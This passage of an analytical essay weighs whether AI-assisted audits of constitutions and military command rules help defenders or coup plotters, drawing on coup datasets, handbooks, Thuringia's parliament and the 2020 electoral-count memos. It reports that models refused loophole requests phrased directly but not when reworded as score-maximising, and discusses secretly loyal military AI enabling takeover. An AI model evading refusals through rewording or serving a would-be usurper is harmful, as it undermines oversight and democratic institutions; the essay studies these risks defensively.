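Nobody has measured a comparable rate for weaknesses in institutions. It might be lower, because few people search a small country's constitution for ways to seize power, and nobody pays them for each report. But a constitution is far shorter than a browser's code and may stay the same for a century, so each generation of lawyers has another chance to notice a gap. The people with the strongest motive to look, such as a leader nearing the end of his last permitted term, also tend to know the rules well.

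AI probably raises the rate of rediscovery. Herr and colleagues observe that when a tool is widely available, malicious parties are more likely to have it too and to find the same flaws with it. If a ministry and a plotter give the same statute to the same model, their lists of weaknesses will probably overlap much more than those of two teams of lawyers would. The 2017 rates are therefore better treated as a minimum for public law, which affects how long an embargo on a finding can be useful.

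### If plotters can use an equal model

If a plotter can run a model as good as the auditor's, keeping a finding secret only helps until he thinks to ask his model for weaknesses. Open-weight models make this plausible, because a developer cannot monitor or withdraw a model that people have downloaded. Liu and colleagues repeated their trial with four other open-weight models, three of them with only about four or five billion active parameters. Each rediscovered between 46% and 52% of the historical loopholes. Repeating their training method takes some skill, but sampling many answers from a model takes very little.

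However, a model as good as the auditors' does not give a plotter access to their documents. A plotter outside the army has no copy of its restricted regulations to give the model, so secrecy can protect findings about command arrangements for much longer than findings about published law.

Restricting access to the strongest models could extend the delay that secrecy provides. Mosk offers the best evidence for this, though it comes from software. He compared the firms in Project Glasswing with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms had already barred from using its models. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the project's launch. Most of the fall came from flaws that attackers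 were already exploiting when the firms disclosed them.

The share fell because the firms disclosed many more flaws that nobody was exploiting, while the number of exploited flaws did not change. This suggests that defenders with a better model found flaws attackers had not yet found, and that disclosing them did not lead to more attacks. It does not show that the firms suffered fewer attacks. Mosk also observed only a few months, during which Anthropic chose which firms to help, and he could not see whether users installed the fixes.

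Institutions would need a longer head start than software firms did. If a parliament takes two years to amend an election law, a six-month lead over plotters would leave the weakness open to them for the other eighteen months. Restricting access also leaves some defenders out. Mosk notes that Glasswing created a gap in software security between countries. A small state whose election office is not on a provider's list would have to audit itself with a weaker model, while a foreign government could search that state's laws with a strong model of its own.

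Restricting access to powerful AI models does nothing to stop a plotter who is an approved user. In the extreme case, which Forethought describes, a leader has exclusive access to the best AI. In a more ordinary case, a government obtains a powerful model for defensive work, and the plotter is the official who controls the account.

### Providers' rules and the auditor's question

AI companies also try to control how people use the models available to them. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models includes a short list of things Claude must never do, one of which is to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the armed forces or the economy. In less extreme cases, Claude is supposed to consider whether the people gaining power are using a fair process, are still constrained by courts and elections, and are acting openly.

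OpenAI has used more general terms. The September 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, ruled out uses that undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic processes. Its October 2025 usage policies also prohibited election interference. Both companies revise these documents often.

A request for help planning a coup clearly breaks such rules, but a plotter does not need to mention a coup. He can ask which steps in certifying an election depend on a single official, and an election office preparing a reform would ask the same thing. No one can tell from the question how the person asking gained power or whether he is accountable to a court.

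Liu and colleagues found that whether a model refused depended more on a request's wording than on its purpose. Models often refused when asked directly for loopholes in realistic institutions. They almost never refused when asked to maximise a score under the same rules, although their answers exploited the loopholes. When asked to review their own output, models flagged only 37% of the loopholes they had found. The study tested open-weight models, and the leading providers can add monitoring and account checks that a downloaded model lacks.

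Stricter refusals might hinder auditors more than plotters. Auditors usually describe their work honestly, and an honest description of an audit is full of alarming words. Security researchers have already had this problem. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* reports that requests to include Mythos and Claude Opus 4.8 in its tests were repeatedly denied on the grounds of cybersecurity risk. A plotter can reword his question or switch to an open model, but procurement rules may tie a public body to one provider.

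Providers could instead check who is asking, as Anthropic did when it chose the firms for Glasswing. A known election office could then run a full audit, while strangers would get a more limited service. This check would work reasonably well against a colonel or a private conspirator. But a minister planning to overturn an election would pass it, because his account, his office and his stated reason for asking would all be genuine. A provider could require a second institution, such as a court or an opposition-led committee, to approve such an audit and receive the same results.

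## Is knowledge what plotters lack? Evidence from military coups

The argument for secrecy also assumes that plotters fail, or never start, because they do not know where institutions are weak. Military coups offer the best test of this, because political scientists have recorded how hundreds of them ended.

### How often coups succeed

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting chief executive. They count it as a success if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. They found 457 attempts, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded.

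The success rate was similar in most of the world. Plotters succeeded in 51.5% of Africa's 169 attempts and 48.3% of the 145 in the Americas. Europe had only 12 attempts, and a third of them succeeded. Attempts were most frequent in the mid-1960s and have become rarer since, with smaller peaks in the mid-1970s and early 1990s. From 2003 to 2010, 12 of 18 attempts succeeded.

The success rate depends partly on what researchers count. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists 472 realised coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. Plotters succeeded in about 54% of the cases in which they acted, or about 41% if conspiracies count as failures. Powell and Thyne exclude self-coups. They also exclude plots and rumours, because governments sometimes invent these to justify repression. Their online data already include an attempt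 in Niger on 29 August 2026, but are due for substantial revision.

It is hard to tell from a failure rate of one half whether plotters lack something an audit could supply, because plotters choose when to act. Capozza (2026) argues in *When Coups Win* that they move as soon as their chances of success justify the risk of hanging. If so, the success rate reflects how much risk plotters will accept and is little evidence about the governments they attack.

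Audit findings that help plotters could cause more coups without making the average coup more successful. A plotter who wants power as much as he fears the punishment for failing will act once his chance of success passes 50%. One who fears punishment twice as much as he wants power will wait until it passes two thirds. If a finding raises the first plotter's chance from 40% to 55%, he goes ahead with a coup he would otherwise have dropped, but the success rate across all coups hardly changes. Capozza's model is theoretical, but it is a good reason not to treat a steady success rate as proof that information makes no difference.

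Powell and Thyne's definition also limits the data to plotters from inside the state, who usually know its weak points already. Someone who wanted to overthrow a government but had no idea how to begin would never appear in the records. Because the data cannot show how many people never tried because they did not know how, what happened during particular coups is better evidence.

### Officers back the side they expect to win

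In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied why some coup attempts succeed and others fail. He drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants and his own dataset of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000.

Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, a situation in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's review of the book, *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). Officers on both sides serve in the same army, and few want to kill colleagues or start a civil war, so each tries to work out which side the others will back and joins that side even if he dislikes it. Earlier writers had treated a coup as a battle, which the stronger or more skilful side wins, or as an election, in which officers back the side they agree with.

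Singh studied seven coup attempts in Ghana between 1967 and 1981. According to the historian Danny Orbach's *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), most of the officers Singh interviewed there said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose. They said they had considered their own interests and their responsibility for their soldiers, and had backed the side more likely to win.

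This explains how a small group can take over an army even if most of its officers support the government. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on AI and coups, describes the process in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Each officer is unsure whether the others support the government, and it is dangerous to ask. If the plotters appear to have wide support and nobody contradicts them, officers who would have resisted as a group stay quiet.

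Singh also found that coups led by senior generals succeed more often than those led by junior officers. He attributes this to the generals' influence over what other officers hear and believe. But generals also tend to know more about how the army works, so the pattern alone doesn't show whether their success comes from shaping other officers' expectations or from inside knowledge.

The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed even though its plotters included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, who knew the state's weak points as well as anyone. Singh argues that the plotters also had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president who opposed them. But Yeltsin's side convinced the public and the army that the plotters were weak and that soldiers were deserting them. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey, cancelled their attack on the parliament building, and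 lost power within three days.

Orbach accepts much of this theory but thinks Singh relies too heavily on Ghana and wrongly dismisses ideology. One of his counterexamples is the attempt to overthrow Hitler on 20 July 1944. The conspirators had an excellent blueprint, adapted from Operation Valkyrie, the army's own emergency plan for unrest inside Germany. Early that afternoon, assurances that the whole army had joined swayed many officers, but support collapsed after the radio announced that Hitler was alive. Orbach attributes this to soldiers admiring Hitler so much that no officer could believe the army would turn against him while he lived.

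His other main example is the revolt in Tokyo in February 1936. Junior officers led more than a thousand soldiers, assassinated political and military leaders, and occupied much of the city centre. Some undecided officers seemed ready to join them. Then the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down. Officers regarded his authority as divine, so nobody important could keep supporting the revolt.

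Both cases count against Singh's claim that ideology is irrelevant, because ideology shaped what officers expected their colleagues to do. But they give little support to the idea that plotters lack knowledge of weak points. The conspirators in Berlin had a detailed plan, and those in Tokyo had already seized the positions they wanted. Both groups failed when other officers stopped expecting them to win.

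Knowledge can still make a small difference. In Turkey in July 2016, the plotters seized a major television station and broadcast to the nation. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan reached the public anyway through an aide's phone, crowds surrounded the tanks, and the main opposition parties condemned the coup. A competent adviser might have warned the plotters that seizing one station is no longer enough to control what the public hears. Defenders can use the same lesson to make sure that a government and its parliament have several independent ways to reach the public and the army in an emergency.

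So plotters do lack knowledge, mostly of how other people will behave. An auditor will not usually learn this from reading command regulations, but might learn it by interviewing officers or asking a model to predict how each unit would react.

### When a report changes what it describes

Publishing a finding about how soldiers would behave can change how they behave, whereas a software flaw exists whether or not anyone writes about it. If a respected institute reports that the army would not resist a coup, officers will read the report, and each will know that the others have read it too.

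A simple game illustrates this. Two commanders, A and B, each decide whether to stay loyal or join a coup, without knowing what the other will do. The coup succeeds only if both join. The numbers are invented and represent how good each outcome is for each commander.

| | B stays loyal | B joins |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays loyal** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets −5 |
| **A joins** | A gets −5, B gets 0 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

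Both commanders prefer the lawful government (a payoff of 4 each) to a successful coup (3 each). A commander who joins the coup alone goes to prison. If only one stays loyal, he has to fight his colleague, which is better than prison but worse than either peaceful outcome.

If A is sure that B will stay loyal, A should stay loyal too, since 4 is better than −5. If A is sure that B will join the revolt, A should join, since 3 is better than 0. Loyalty and revolt are therefore both stable, because once both commanders expect the same outcome, neither gains by acting differently.

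When A is unsure whether B will join, his choice depends on *p*, the probability he assigns to B joining. Staying loyal is worth 4(1 − *p*) to him on average, and joining is worth 3*p* − 5(1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is 0.75, so A joins only if he thinks B is more than 75% likely to join.

Suppose each commander initially puts this at 20%. Loyalty is then worth 3.2 and joining −3.4, so both stay loyal. An institute then reports that the army would not resist a coup, and each commander's estimate rises to 80%. Loyalty is now worth 0.8 and joining 1.4, so both join, although neither likes the government less or has learned of a new gap in the rules.

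The effect depends on the report being public. If only A received it and he knew that B had not, he would have much less reason to think that B's intentions had changed. With a public report, A has to consider what B will conclude from it and what B will think A has concluded.

The report does not have to be correct, either. The auditors may wrongly conclude that two loyal commanders would turn disloyal, but if the commanders believe the report, they will do so. Bostrom's definition, which excludes false findings, therefore fits this case awkwardly.

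Public information can also make a coup less likely. *Coordination, Learning, and Coups*, an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, models an army of many officers who each want to join a coup only if others do. Once a government has survived an attempt, all the officers know it is fairly strong. They may then not rebel, however dissatisfied they become, because each expects the others not to. The model also has other possible outcomes, so surviving one attempt does not guarantee that a government is safe from another.

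Some statistical evidence points the other way. In an LSE student project, *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup*, a coup in the past five years is associated with a rise of about 10 percentage points in predicted risk. The project suggests that past coups show later plotters that a coup is feasible and make it easier for them to coordinate. The two results are compatible if officers become more confident after coups that succeed and more cautious after those that fail. But countries with recent coups also have weak courts and politically powerful armies, which could explain much of the association.

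None of these studies measured the effect of a published audit. Singh's evidence concerns what officers heard during a coup, when they had hours to decide and few ways to check it. Officers reading a report in peacetime can discuss it, and many would dismiss it. In a mature democracy, officers may think the chance of their colleagues joining a coup is near zero. A pessimistic report might raise that estimate to 5%, still far below any plausible threshold for joining one themselves. Such a report is most dangerous where officers already doubt one another's loyalty.

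The government could also make a coup less likely by protecting commanders who resist. Suppose the law protects a commander who resists alone and other forces come quickly to help him, so that this outcome of the game is worth 2 to him instead of 0. Each commander would then need to be 90% sure that the other would join the coup before joining it himself. The government can announce this protection publicly, and it works better if every officer has heard of it.

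Auditors can avoid much of the problem by reporting rules and leaving out forecasts of how people would behave. If a ministry learns that an order needs only one official's approval, it knows what to change. Adding that the garrison would probably obey the order helps little with the repair and could unsettle the garrison. A forecast about particular units carries some of the same dangers as a list of officers who would refuse an unlawful order. A ministry that needs a forecast can ask for it separately, but that doesn't settle who else should see it.

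### Two handbooks for seizing power

If a lack of know-how held plotters back, published manuals ought to have helped them. The Italian writer Curzio Malaparte published the best-known early manual, *Technique du coup d'état*, in Paris in 1931. Its cases include the Bolshevik revolution, Mussolini's rise and the chance that Hitler would take power in Germany.

Malaparte believed that plotters lacked knowledge. He thought that revolutionaries of both right and left had wasted their opportunities in 1919 and 1920 because they did not understand the modern technique that Leon Trotsky had demonstrated in Russia. In his view, their methods were so out of date that even weak governments could defeat them by traditional means.

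One of his examples, the Kapp Putsch of March 1920, can also be explained by the plotters' failure to get enough people to obey them. Better technique might have helped Wolfgang Kapp's supporters, but they had already taken Berlin. They held it for several days and gave up after workers began a general strike and civil servants refused to cooperate.

The book dealt with defending a state as well as capturing one, so Malaparte could present it as useful to democrats. Álvaro de Diego (2017) is sceptical about his motives. He allows that Malaparte may have become a firm defender of democratic freedoms by 1948, but in 1931 Malaparte was hoping the Fascist government would make him an ambassador, and he consulted Mussolini himself about publishing the book in French. De Diego thinks Malaparte drifted away from fascism more out of thwarted ambition than conviction. This doesn't show that the book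 helped a plotter, but it is a reason to be wary of an author's later account of why he published.

Edward Luttwak, a strategist then advising oil companies on political risk, published *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook* in 1968. He had been following the many coups in newly independent African states and in the Middle East, and he wrote up what he thought they had in common as a set of instructions. In its description of the revised edition, Luttwak (2016), *Coup d'État*, his publisher says the book "inspired anti-coup precautions around the world".

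Luttwak defends the book on similar grounds. In the Statecraft interview *How to Stage a Coup*, he says that governments everywhere worked backwards from his instructions to protect themselves, which he calls a "megalomaniac explanation" for the later decline in coups. They moved armoured units away from their capitals, for example, or put relatives in command of them. He says Hafez al-Assad's government in Syria took all the right precautions. He adds that these protections are now starting to fail because governments never updated them.

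The dates do not fit his claim well. Luttwak says that coups were very common until about two years after the book came out and then stopped. Powell and Thyne's figures show a long decline with interruptions, including a burst in the mid-to-late 1970s, when plotters carried out three to nine successful coups a year. Governments also had plenty of reason to protect themselves without reading Luttwak, since many had seen neighbouring governments overthrown. Some rulers may well have used his book, but this evidence does not show that it caused the decline.

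Even if he is right, the defenders who benefited were not necessarily defending a constitution. A ruler who gives his nephew command of the tanks makes a coup less likely, but he also makes himself harder to remove by any other means. An audit could similarly help a government that wanted to stay in power unlawfully, by showing it which gaps to close because its rivals might use them and which to leave open because it might need them.

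The evidence that plotters used these handbooks is largely anecdotal. The most famous anecdote concerns General Mohamed Oufkir, a powerful Moroccan minister who turned against King Hassan II. In August 1972, air force pilots fired on the king's airliner, but it landed safely. Luttwak told Statecraft that the king then shot Oufkir in his office and that the general bled to death over a copy of *Coup d'État*. Luttwak said another minister promised him that copy but died before delivering it.

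The Spectator Australia instead reports a rumour that someone found the book on Oufkir's body, and it dates the failed coup to 1971. Luttwak has an obvious interest in the story and does not claim to have seen the copy. Even if Oufkir owned one, it may not have helped him. He had spent years at the centre of the Moroccan security services, and his plan failed because the king survived.

A second anecdote concerns a later coup manual by David Hebditch and a co-author. Hebditch writes that the FBI seized a copy in a raid on people planning a coup in the American state of Georgia. A reviewer for Small Wars Journal found it hard to tell the book's fictional episodes from its factual claims.

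Owning a manual is weak evidence of uplift, because a plotter may buy one after he has already decided to act. Showing uplift would require identifying a choice he made because of the book and explaining how it improved his chances, and none of these stories does that.

Luttwak's handbook described coups in general and left readers to apply its advice to a particular country, whereas an institutional audit would name the country, the regulation and the official. The poor record of general manuals therefore suggests only that general know-how was not what most plotters lacked. It does not prove that a specific audit finding would be equally useless to them.

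Luttwak's own account supports this. He told Statecraft that armies and police forces look like machines on an organisation chart but consist of people, only some of whom have commanders they would follow anywhere. A coup depends on coordinating the people who control armed units. A plotter can learn from a book that he needs those people, but he still has to persuade them.

Self-coups, which Davidson describes as long contests, may be different. Knowledge of the rules probably matters more to a leader who proceeds by formally legal steps than to a general who uses force, because the leader needs to know which steps the law allows and who can block them. But he too needs officials and soldiers who will go along.

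### If AI replaces the people a plotter needs

The evidence from past coups applies to plotters who need other people, and Forethought argues that AI could remove that need. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who may refuse orders they consider wrong. Sufficiently advanced AI systems loyal to one person or a small group could replace them. A leader with such systems would no longer have to win over the officers whose expectations decide a coup.

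Suppose a machine that always copies A replaces B in the game above. A no longer has to guess what his counterpart will do. He gets 4 if he stays loyal and 3 if he seizes power, so he stays loyal. But a commander who valued ruling the country at 5 would seize power, with no risk of acting alone. Fear of that risk had kept both commanders loyal when each thought the other probably would be.

Knowledge would then matter much more to a plotter. He would want to know who can give orders to the automated units, who can change their instructions, and what they do when an order conflicts with the law. He could act on the answers without asking any officer for support. An audit of an automated army would record these same facts, so the kind of finding that does little for a plotter today could give him a workable plan for seizing power.

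Some findings of this kind are already public. Forethought imagines an army that hurriedly buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule about which comes first. In some situations, the robots would then follow unlawful orders. Davidson told AXRP that under current American law it might be entirely legal to program military robots simply to obey the commander-in-chief. The fix is to set the order of priority in law before the army buys the robots.

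Forethought's argument depends on large changes that may not happen. AI models would have to become much better, and armies would also have to give machines the work that now requires soldiers' consent. If an army automated its supply depots but kept human crews in its tanks, a plotter would still have to persuade those crews.

Automation could also make some coups harder. Developers could build machines that refuse unlawful orders more reliably than frightened soldiers do. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers and that no one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. A plotter would then need to control several systems, much as plotters now need the support of several commanders.

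These safeguards have weaknesses. Davidson points out that if 10% of the machines were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis, the 10% might be enough for him to seize power. A machine designed to stay out of political disputes could help a plotter by doing nothing. Forethought also admits that it is hard to specify what a system should do when authorities disagree about what the law requires, or when someone gives it false information about events.

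It is also unclear who would gain most from an audit in such a world. A colonel or an outside group would gain more than a head of state who already had the best AI. The legislature might gain the most, because it could use the findings to set conditions before approving the purchase of the machines. Once they are in service, whoever commands them may be able to block fixes to any weaknesses found.

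## Published audits of constitutional procedures and what followed

In Germany, a team of legal researchers warned of a gap in a state parliament's rules five months before a party tried to exploit it. In the United States, law professors had written for years about the weak points of an 1887 statute before lawyers working for President Donald Trump tried to use them to overturn the 2020 election. Both attempts failed, and there is an unusually full record of what the scholars had published and what the party and Trump's lawyers did.

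### Thuringia's parliament and its oldest member

In early summer 2023, the team behind Verfassungsblog, an open-access website on constitutional law, decided to study what an authoritarian populist party could do with state power in Thuringia, an eastern German state of 2.1 million people. They had in mind the far-right Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), which later led the polls for the September 2024 state election.

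Max Steinbeis, the website's founder, had tried something similar in 2019 with an essay about a charismatic "people's chancellor" who takes over Germany's institutions. The Irish Times' *German constitutional expert sounds AfD alarm* calls the essay a "populist blueprint" for remaking the constitutional court, election law and the constitution itself. Steinbeis remembers many people telling him the scenario was totally unrealistic.

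The team interviewed 140 politicians, officials, judges, academics and people in cultural and civic groups, according to Verfassungsblog's *Das Thüringen-Projekt* (2025), the project's final report. Donors gave €191,897 for the work. The researchers wrote scenarios in which a party abused a rule, asked specialists whether each was legally and politically plausible, and then revised them. They did not use AI for this, but the project was otherwise an institutional audit.

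In April 2024 the team took proposals in seven fields to the state parliament. Beck, Jaschinski and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Rechtsstaatliche Resilienz in Thüringen stärken* that legislators could fix the weak points fairly easily.

| Weak point | Proposed repair | Where the change belongs |
|---|---|---|
| A third of the parliament can block the election of constitutional judges | Clear rules for stand-ins, and a substitute way of electing judges | Statute and constitution |
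| The state premier can end public broadcasting treaties alone | Parliament must consent | Constitution |
| Unclear rules on who may propose the parliament's president | Let all groups propose candidates after a failed vote | Rules of procedure |
| The civic education agency rests on a government order | Give it a basis in law | Statute |
| Ministers or the parliament's president can replace certain neutral officials, such as the police chief, without giving reasons | Remove those posts from the list of political appointments | Statute |
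| The government might hold non-binding referendums as campaign tools | Rule them out | Constitution |
| A secret ballot and an unclear third round in electing the premier | An open vote and a clearer rule | Constitution |

Four of these repairs depended wholly or partly on amending the state constitution, which requires a two-thirds majority. Once the AfD held more than a third of the seats, it could block those amendments.

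The third fix was a short rule change that needed only a simple majority. The largest group could propose the parliament's president. If its candidate failed, the rules allowed new candidates in further rounds but did not specify who could propose them. Until there is a president, the oldest member chairs the session and interprets the rules. Beck and colleagues warned that an AfD member in the chair might accept only the largest group's candidates, however often they lost. They published replacement wording that let every group propose a candidate and applied the parliament's ordinary run-off rule if nobody won.

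The parliament did not make the change. The outgoing government had no majority, so it would have needed opposition votes. On 1 September the AfD became the largest party, with 32 of the 88 seats.

When the new parliament met on 26 September, its oldest member was Jürgen Treutler of the AfD. The conservative CDU and the left-populist BSW had prepared an amendment that would let every group propose candidates from the first round. Treutler refused to let members vote on it before they elected a president, and the session ended without an election. The CDU went to the state constitutional court, which ordered Treutler the next night to allow the vote. On 28 September the parliament changed its rules and elected a CDU member, Thadäus König, as its president.

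Steinbeis writes in the final report that the session followed the team's scenario almost exactly. He adds that changing the parliament's rules in time would have spared Thuringia the spectacle, but that a majority for the change emerged only when it was too late.

The April scenario matched events a little less closely than he suggests. In the scenario, the trouble began after the AfD's candidate had lost twice, whereas Treutler stopped the session before the first ballot. But the team had correctly identified the office, the rule and the kind of abuse to expect.

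### Did the warning help the AfD?

The April paper named the rule and explained how a hostile chairman could interpret it. A finding most often becomes a blueprint at this level of detail. The AfD could have taken the idea from the paper, which was free to download.

The AfD probably didn't need the audit to find the weakness, since a party that expects to be the largest in a parliament has good reason to read the rules on electing its president. Beck and colleagues cite two legal commentaries on the state constitution that had already discussed who may propose candidates after a failed vote. The role of opening a new parliament's first session had also been controversial before. In 2017 the federal parliament gave that role to its longest-serving member instead of its oldest, which many observers saw as a move against the AfD.

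The paper may have lent some support to the AfD's legal argument that a parliament without a president was not yet constituted and so could not change its rules. Beck and colleagues had written that the parliament is constituted only once it has elected a president, but they took this from a legal commentary that was also available to the AfD's lawyers. The constitutional court ruled against the party.

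For several of the other weak points, the AfD either had announced its aims or could copy a foreign government. Its leader in Thuringia, Björn Höcke, had already targeted the civic education agency in a published five-point plan. To illustrate the danger of political appointments, Beck and colleagues cite the Slovak premier Robert Fico, who replaced his country's police chief at the start of his term. They use Viktor Orbán's "national consultations" in Hungary to show the danger of government-run referendums.

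Steinbeis gives his own reason why such findings add little to what plotters know. When an interviewer for Robert Bosch Stiftung's *Resilience of democracy* (2025) compared him to a white-hat hacker, who looks for flaws in a system in order to fix them, he said the comparison had some truth but was also misleading. Nobody sits in a basement cracking the constitution with specialist knowledge, he said, because the points of attack are "often relatively obvious" to anyone who sees institutions as instruments. He thinks authoritarian populists already see them that way, because they consider themselves the true representatives of the people. They therefore do not need institutions to make their rule legitimate and value them only as a means to power.

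In the same interview Steinbeis said that the research had turned up "some astonishing points", and gave the oldest member's chair as his example. The two remarks are consistent if the weakness surprised lawyers who had never thought about abuse but was obvious to a party that had. He also publishes findings for a living, so he has a reason to believe that they are harmless. Still, the evidence from Thuringia supports him, because the AfD needed no hidden information for what it did on 26 September, only a willing member who was old enough.

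The warning seems to have helped the defenders more. The CDU and BSW arrived with an amendment already drafted, and the court ruled within about a day. The project team believe their work helped people in the chamber understand what was at stake. This is their own assessment, but it is plausible because they had interviewed many of the people involved and presented the problem in the parliament.

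Steinbeis told the Bosch foundation that the AfD responded to its defeat by calling the court biased and corrupt, and he expects the party to use that accusation as a pretext for taking control of the court if it ever governs. If he is right, the failed attempt still helped the AfD, but again the party did not need a researcher to point this out.

### The "playbook" debate

The Thuringia researchers worried throughout about helping the people they were warning against. In a retrospective on Verfassungsblog, Jannik Jaschinski, Marie Müller-Elmau and Friedrich Zillessen (2025) write that they neither wanted nor were entitled to write authoritarians a "playbook". Interviewees and audiences kept raising the concern, and the team brought it to their weekly meetings.

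By then they had collected detailed information about court organisation, broadcasting licences, administrative powers and registers of historic monuments. They were an open-access publisher, and their instinct was to release everything so that the public would know as much as the insiders. But they did not know how much was too much to publish, or how much the populists already knew. They concluded that the dilemma has no fully satisfactory solution, even though authoritarian parties in different countries clearly exchange ideas and use similar strategies.

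In the end, the team decided against publishing a detailed operating manual. It published example scenarios that showed how the strategy works but left out, as the team put it, every rivet and screw in the engine room. The scenarios appeared in a podcast, a play and a book published in the summer of 2024. By the end of that year, the team had held 193 events, including 67 workshops, some of them for judges, prosecutors and teachers, who worked through cases from their own professions.

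This compromise is hard to judge from outside because the details they withheld are still unpublished. The April paper suggests one sensible way to draw the line. In it, the researchers explained fairly fully how each rule could be abused, but they also supplied a repair, usually with the exact wording, and gave it to the body that could pass it. A legislator could not have understood the amendment on proposing candidates without knowing what it was meant to prevent.

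That approach has limited reach because, according to the team, changing the law alone cannot remove most of the weak points they found. For example, no statute can guarantee that a district administrator will apply immigration law fairly. Publishing such weak points can still prepare officials and citizens to recognise an abuse and challenge it in court, and the team helped to set up a legal aid scheme for that purpose. But one example is usually enough to prepare them, and a complete list of weak points that the law cannot fix would give more extra help to a plotter than to a teacher or a clerk.

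One of Steinbeis's older findings did lead to a constitutional amendment. He and his colleagues had warned that a simple majority in the federal parliament could change the Federal Constitutional Court's structure, the number of judges and how they were chosen. A party with a bare majority could have packed the court or divided it up. Steinbeis gave evidence to the parliament's legal committee in November 2024, and in December the main parties wrote the court's basic structure into the constitution, including its sixteen judges and their twelve-year terms.

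Legislators closed most of a gap that Steinbeis had described in public five years earlier, and no federal government had used it in the meantime. He told the Bosch foundation that a simple majority can therefore no longer manipulate the court's composition. This slightly overstates the change, because the requirement of a two-thirds vote to elect a judge remains in ordinary law, which a simple majority can amend. The parties that made the change also had a motive that is often missing, since together they still held two thirds of the seats and could see that they might soon lose that majority.

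### Scholarship on the Electoral Count Act

The American case concerns the last step in electing a president. Voters in each state choose electors, who meet in December, vote for a president and send certificates of their votes to Congress. Congress meets on 6 January to count the votes, and the vice-president presides as president of the Senate. Under the Twelfth Amendment to the constitution, the vice-president opens the certificates, "and the votes shall then be counted". The amendment does not specify who counts them or who chooses between two sets of electors that both claim to represent the same state.

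After the disputed election of 1876, Congress tried to fill this gap with the Electoral Count Act of 1887. Few people paid the act much attention until the 2000 presidential election, which ended in the Supreme Court.

Vasan Kesavan (2002), in *Is the Electoral Count Act Unconstitutional?*, argued over some 160 pages that the heart of the act was invalid. He asked where Congress got the power to regulate the count, and how the Congress of 1887 could bind later ones. He also doubted the common view that Congress, not the vice-president, counts the votes. But he thought counting was a matter of arithmetic, and that Congress had to count every electoral vote, including improper ones. In his view, only a constitutional amendment could solve the problem of improper votes.

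Two years later the law professors Bruce Ackerman and David Fontana published a history of how Thomas Jefferson, as vice-president, presided over the count that made him president. They observed that the constitution leaves the extent of the vice-president's powers "hidden in the passive voice". A writer in the Claremont Review of Books later quoted that passage to defend the argument Trump's lawyers made.

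The work closest to an audit is *Preparing for a Disputed Presidential Election*, published in 2019 by the election law scholar Edward Foley, who described it as an exercise in risk assessment. In his scenario, Trump leads in Pennsylvania on election night in 2020 but falls behind as officials count the remaining ballots, and two rival sets of electors send their votes to Congress. Foley worked through what each side might do next, including a claim by Vice-President Mike Pence that he alone could decide which votes to count. He wrote the paper to persuade Congress to clarify the law before such a dispute arose, but Congress did not do so before the 2020 election.

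### What Trump's lawyers read

After Joe Biden won in November 2020, the lawyers Kenneth Chesebro and John Eastman developed a plan to stop Congress from confirming the result. The plan called for Trump's would-be electors to meet in states he had lost, and for Pence to treat their certificates as a reason not to count Biden's votes.

Their memos setting this out cite surprisingly little of the scholarship on the act. Chesebro's first memo, *The Real Deadline for Settling a State's Electoral Votes* (2020), is dated 18 November and relies mainly on a precedent from Hawaii. In 1960, officials there first declared Richard Nixon the winner, but electors for both Nixon and John F. Kennedy cast votes during a recount. Kennedy won the recount, and Congress counted his electors' votes.

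A second memo, *Important That All Trump-Pence Electors Vote on December 14* (Chesebro, 2020), followed on 6 December. It described a "bold, controversial strategy" that depended on Pence claiming the sole power to count electoral votes. Chesebro conceded that the Supreme Court might well reject this claim, but wrote that the attempt would still draw attention to the campaign's fraud allegations and give the campaign more time to win in court. An arguable reading of the law was therefore enough for his purpose.

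Chesebro used the scholars mostly for public relations. He advised the campaign to present the electors' meeting as routine, and he listed prominent liberals who had treated 6 January as the real deadline. They included his former mentor, Laurence Tribe, and Lawrence Lessig, both of Harvard. Just after the election, Lessig and the commentator Van Jones had written an essay for CNN proposing that both sets of electors meet in Pennsylvania if the state had not yet certified its count. Chesebro argued that it would be hypocritical for Democrats to object when Republicans did the same.

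Neither source supported Chesebro's plan. By 6 December all six states in his memo had certified Biden's victory, so Jones and Lessig's condition was not met. According to Just Security's *Kenneth Chesebro's Misrepresentation of Laurence Tribe Scholarship*, he took the end of a sentence about what Florida's legislature had decided in 2000 and presented it as a general rule.

In *January 6 scenario*, his six-page memo of 3 January 2021, Eastman called the Electoral Count Act "likely unconstitutional" and cited Tribe for the claim that Trump could win if Pence set some states aside. The title of the essay he linked to begins "No, Republicans Cannot Throw the Presidential Election into the House". In both the memo and a two-page version, Eastman claimed "very solid legal authority" for Pence's power and said Tribe had conceded in 2001 that the president of the Senate might be in charge of the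 count. So a determined lawyer could find support even in an article written to show that such a scheme would fail, and an auditor cannot prevent this through careful wording.

The lawyers' emails show that they read more than they cited. On 3 December Eastman (2020) told a correspondent that he had finished "the Foley article", apparently Foley's risk assessment, and found it interesting. In the same email he discussed how to argue that the Twelfth Amendment let the president of the Senate choose between rival electors. On 5 January he sent Kesavan's article to Pence's counsel, Greg Jacob, commenting that there were "very credible arguments on both sides".

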